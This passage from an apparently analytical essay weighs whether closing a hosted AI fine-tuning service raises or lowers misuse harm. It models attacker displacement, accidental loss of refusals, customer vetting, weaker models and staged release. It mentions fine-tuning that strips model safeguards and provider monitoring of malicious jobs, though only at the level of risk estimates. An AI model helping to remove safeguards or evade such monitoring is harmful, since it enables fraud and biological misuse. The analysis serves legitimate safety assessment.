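In the first case, the hosted model is much better at biology than anything an attacker can download, and some attackers give up when they lose access to it. Closing the service cuts the harm from 11 units to 6. In the second case, open models are as good as the hosted model at writing to fraud victims, and the provider's monitoring is effective because fraud takes weeks. Closing the service raises the harm from 2 units to 18.

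The second result depends on an assumption that favors keeping the service open, namely that attackers give up once the provider stops them. A fraudster who would switch to an open model when a service closes can also switch when the provider bans their account. If banned attackers move at the same rate s, the condition becomes

$$s c < (1-d) + d\,s c$$

which, as long as the provider misses at least some attackers, simplifies to

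$$s c < 1$$

The detection rate no longer determines which option does less harm. In the fraud case, two attackers get through and 90% of the 18 banned ones move elsewhere, so the total harm is 18.2 units with the service open and 18 with it closed. The provider's monitoring protects its own servers but hardly anyone else. In the biology case, the harm with the service open rises from 11 units to 13.7, so closing it looks even better than before.

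The truth is probably somewhere in between. Some banned attackers will give up because they have lost time or money, or fear the provider has reported them. A critic who relies on displacement should explain why a ban deters people more than a closure does. Without such a reason, closing the service increases harm only if s × c is above 1, which requires c to be above 1 because s can't exceed 100%.

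That can happen because an attacker who downloads a model can keep it indefinitely, use it without monitoring and share a fine-tuned version with others. If 90% of attackers move (s = 0.9) and each does 1.3 times as much harm (c = 1.3), s × c is 1.17, and closing the service makes things worse even if all the banned attackers would have moved too. But few amateurs can run the largest open models, which lowers both s and c for them.

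Neither number is easy to measure, because developers of open models can't see who is using them. A rise in the number of stripped open models after OpenAI's closure would prove little about the closure's effect, because 10a Labs had found output rising quickly before it.

An open service also produces information about misuse. Tse and colleagues suggest that developers study abuse of comparable hosted systems to infer how people might misuse open models. A provider that catches a fraud ring can warn others about its methods, and closing the service removes that source of warnings. The condition above omits this benefit, so a provider that claims the benefit should be able to show what it has learned and whom it has told.

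#### Honest customers move too

Most displaced customers would be honest, and some of their models would lose safeguards by accident. Suppose honest customers run 100,000 fine-tuning jobs a year and 2% of those jobs seriously weaken a model's refusals. If the provider's tests catch three-quarters of the 2,000 weakened models, 500 go into use. If the service closes and half the jobs move to open models that nobody tests, 1,000 weakened models go into use.

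A reviewer can count this as a downside of closing the service without guessing how criminals will behave. But it poses much less danger per model than a deliberate attack, since a weakened customer-service chatbot does little harm unless someone finds and exploits the weakness. The assessment should therefore treat the two kinds of displacement separately.

### How a provider can lower its estimate

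Besides closing its service or accepting a rating of 35, a provider can restrict who gets access, offer a less capable model, or open the service in stages. A good access-matched assessment will reflect each of these measures.

Under the strict standard, providers get no credit for any of them. The hybrid standard is worse for providers, because opening even a small, carefully vetted service raises the rating from 10 to 60. Such a rule discourages companies from offering fine-tuning and gives those that offer it anyway no reason to pay for screening. A provider judged this way has a fair complaint, and a reviewer should ask the assessor for the access-matched figure.

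#### Vetting customers

Vetting mainly reduces the number of attackers. In the earlier calculation, selling only to vetted businesses cut the number of malicious jobs from 20 a year to two. But anyone who gets through the vetting can still get help on 35 of the 100 tasks, so the capability score doesn't change. An assessor who reports only that score will miss the benefit. The reviewer should also look at the estimated number of attempts and at evidence that the checks work, such as how often testers with false identities got accounts.

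The burden of vetting falls mostly on small customers, because a bank can prove who it is more easily than a volunteer group training a model for a minority language. Jeremy Howard's worry that safety rules will reserve the best technology for a few large organizations applies here. A provider could reduce the problem by accepting references from universities or charities, or by giving unvetted customers a weaker model.

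#### Offering a weaker model

Allowing fine-tuning of a weaker model can leave the estimate unchanged. Suppose a provider allows fine-tuning only of an older model, and attackers who fine-tune it get useful help on eight of the 100 tasks. If they already get useful help on ten from the newest model through the ordinary API, the provider's worst single product still scores 10.

However, the eight tasks might not be among the ten. An attacker who used both models could then get help with as many as 18, so the assessor should test the two together. The assessor should also check the older model's score after specialist training, since an old model isn't necessarily harmless.

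This option lowers quality for customers, possibly by enough to make fine-tuning pointless. The insurer has no reason to pay for a fine-tuned older model if it makes more mistakes than the newest general model.

#### Opening access in stages

Z.ai released its open-weight model GLM-5.3 in stages in 2026. According to Tse and colleagues, some of whom work for Z.ai, the company cited the risk that people could use the model for harm as well as good. Vetted security partners first evaluated it in controlled settings. Z.ai then widened access and offered the model through an API. It published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations and release preparations.

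The early stages gave Z.ai a chance to find problems while it could still delay the release, and they could give defenders time to prepare. They don't lower the estimate for the published model, because once the weights were out, an attacker had the same access as if Z.ai had published them on the first day. Z.ai also could no longer go back to an earlier stage.

A company that hosts fine-tuning can restrict access again after expanding it. It might start with 50 vetted customers, submit its own malicious test jobs, and admit more customers only if its checks caught, say, 80% of those jobs. If the rate later fell, it could close the service to newcomers while it fixed the problem. Tse and colleagues recommend retesting the affected parts of a system whenever the way it is released changes, and a provider could apply that rule each time it admits a new group of customers.

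Each stage needs its own estimate. A low estimate might be right while a provider has 50 customers, but not after it opens the service to everyone. If a provider announces that it will vet customers or stage access, the reviewer should leave the estimate unchanged until those restrictions are in force.
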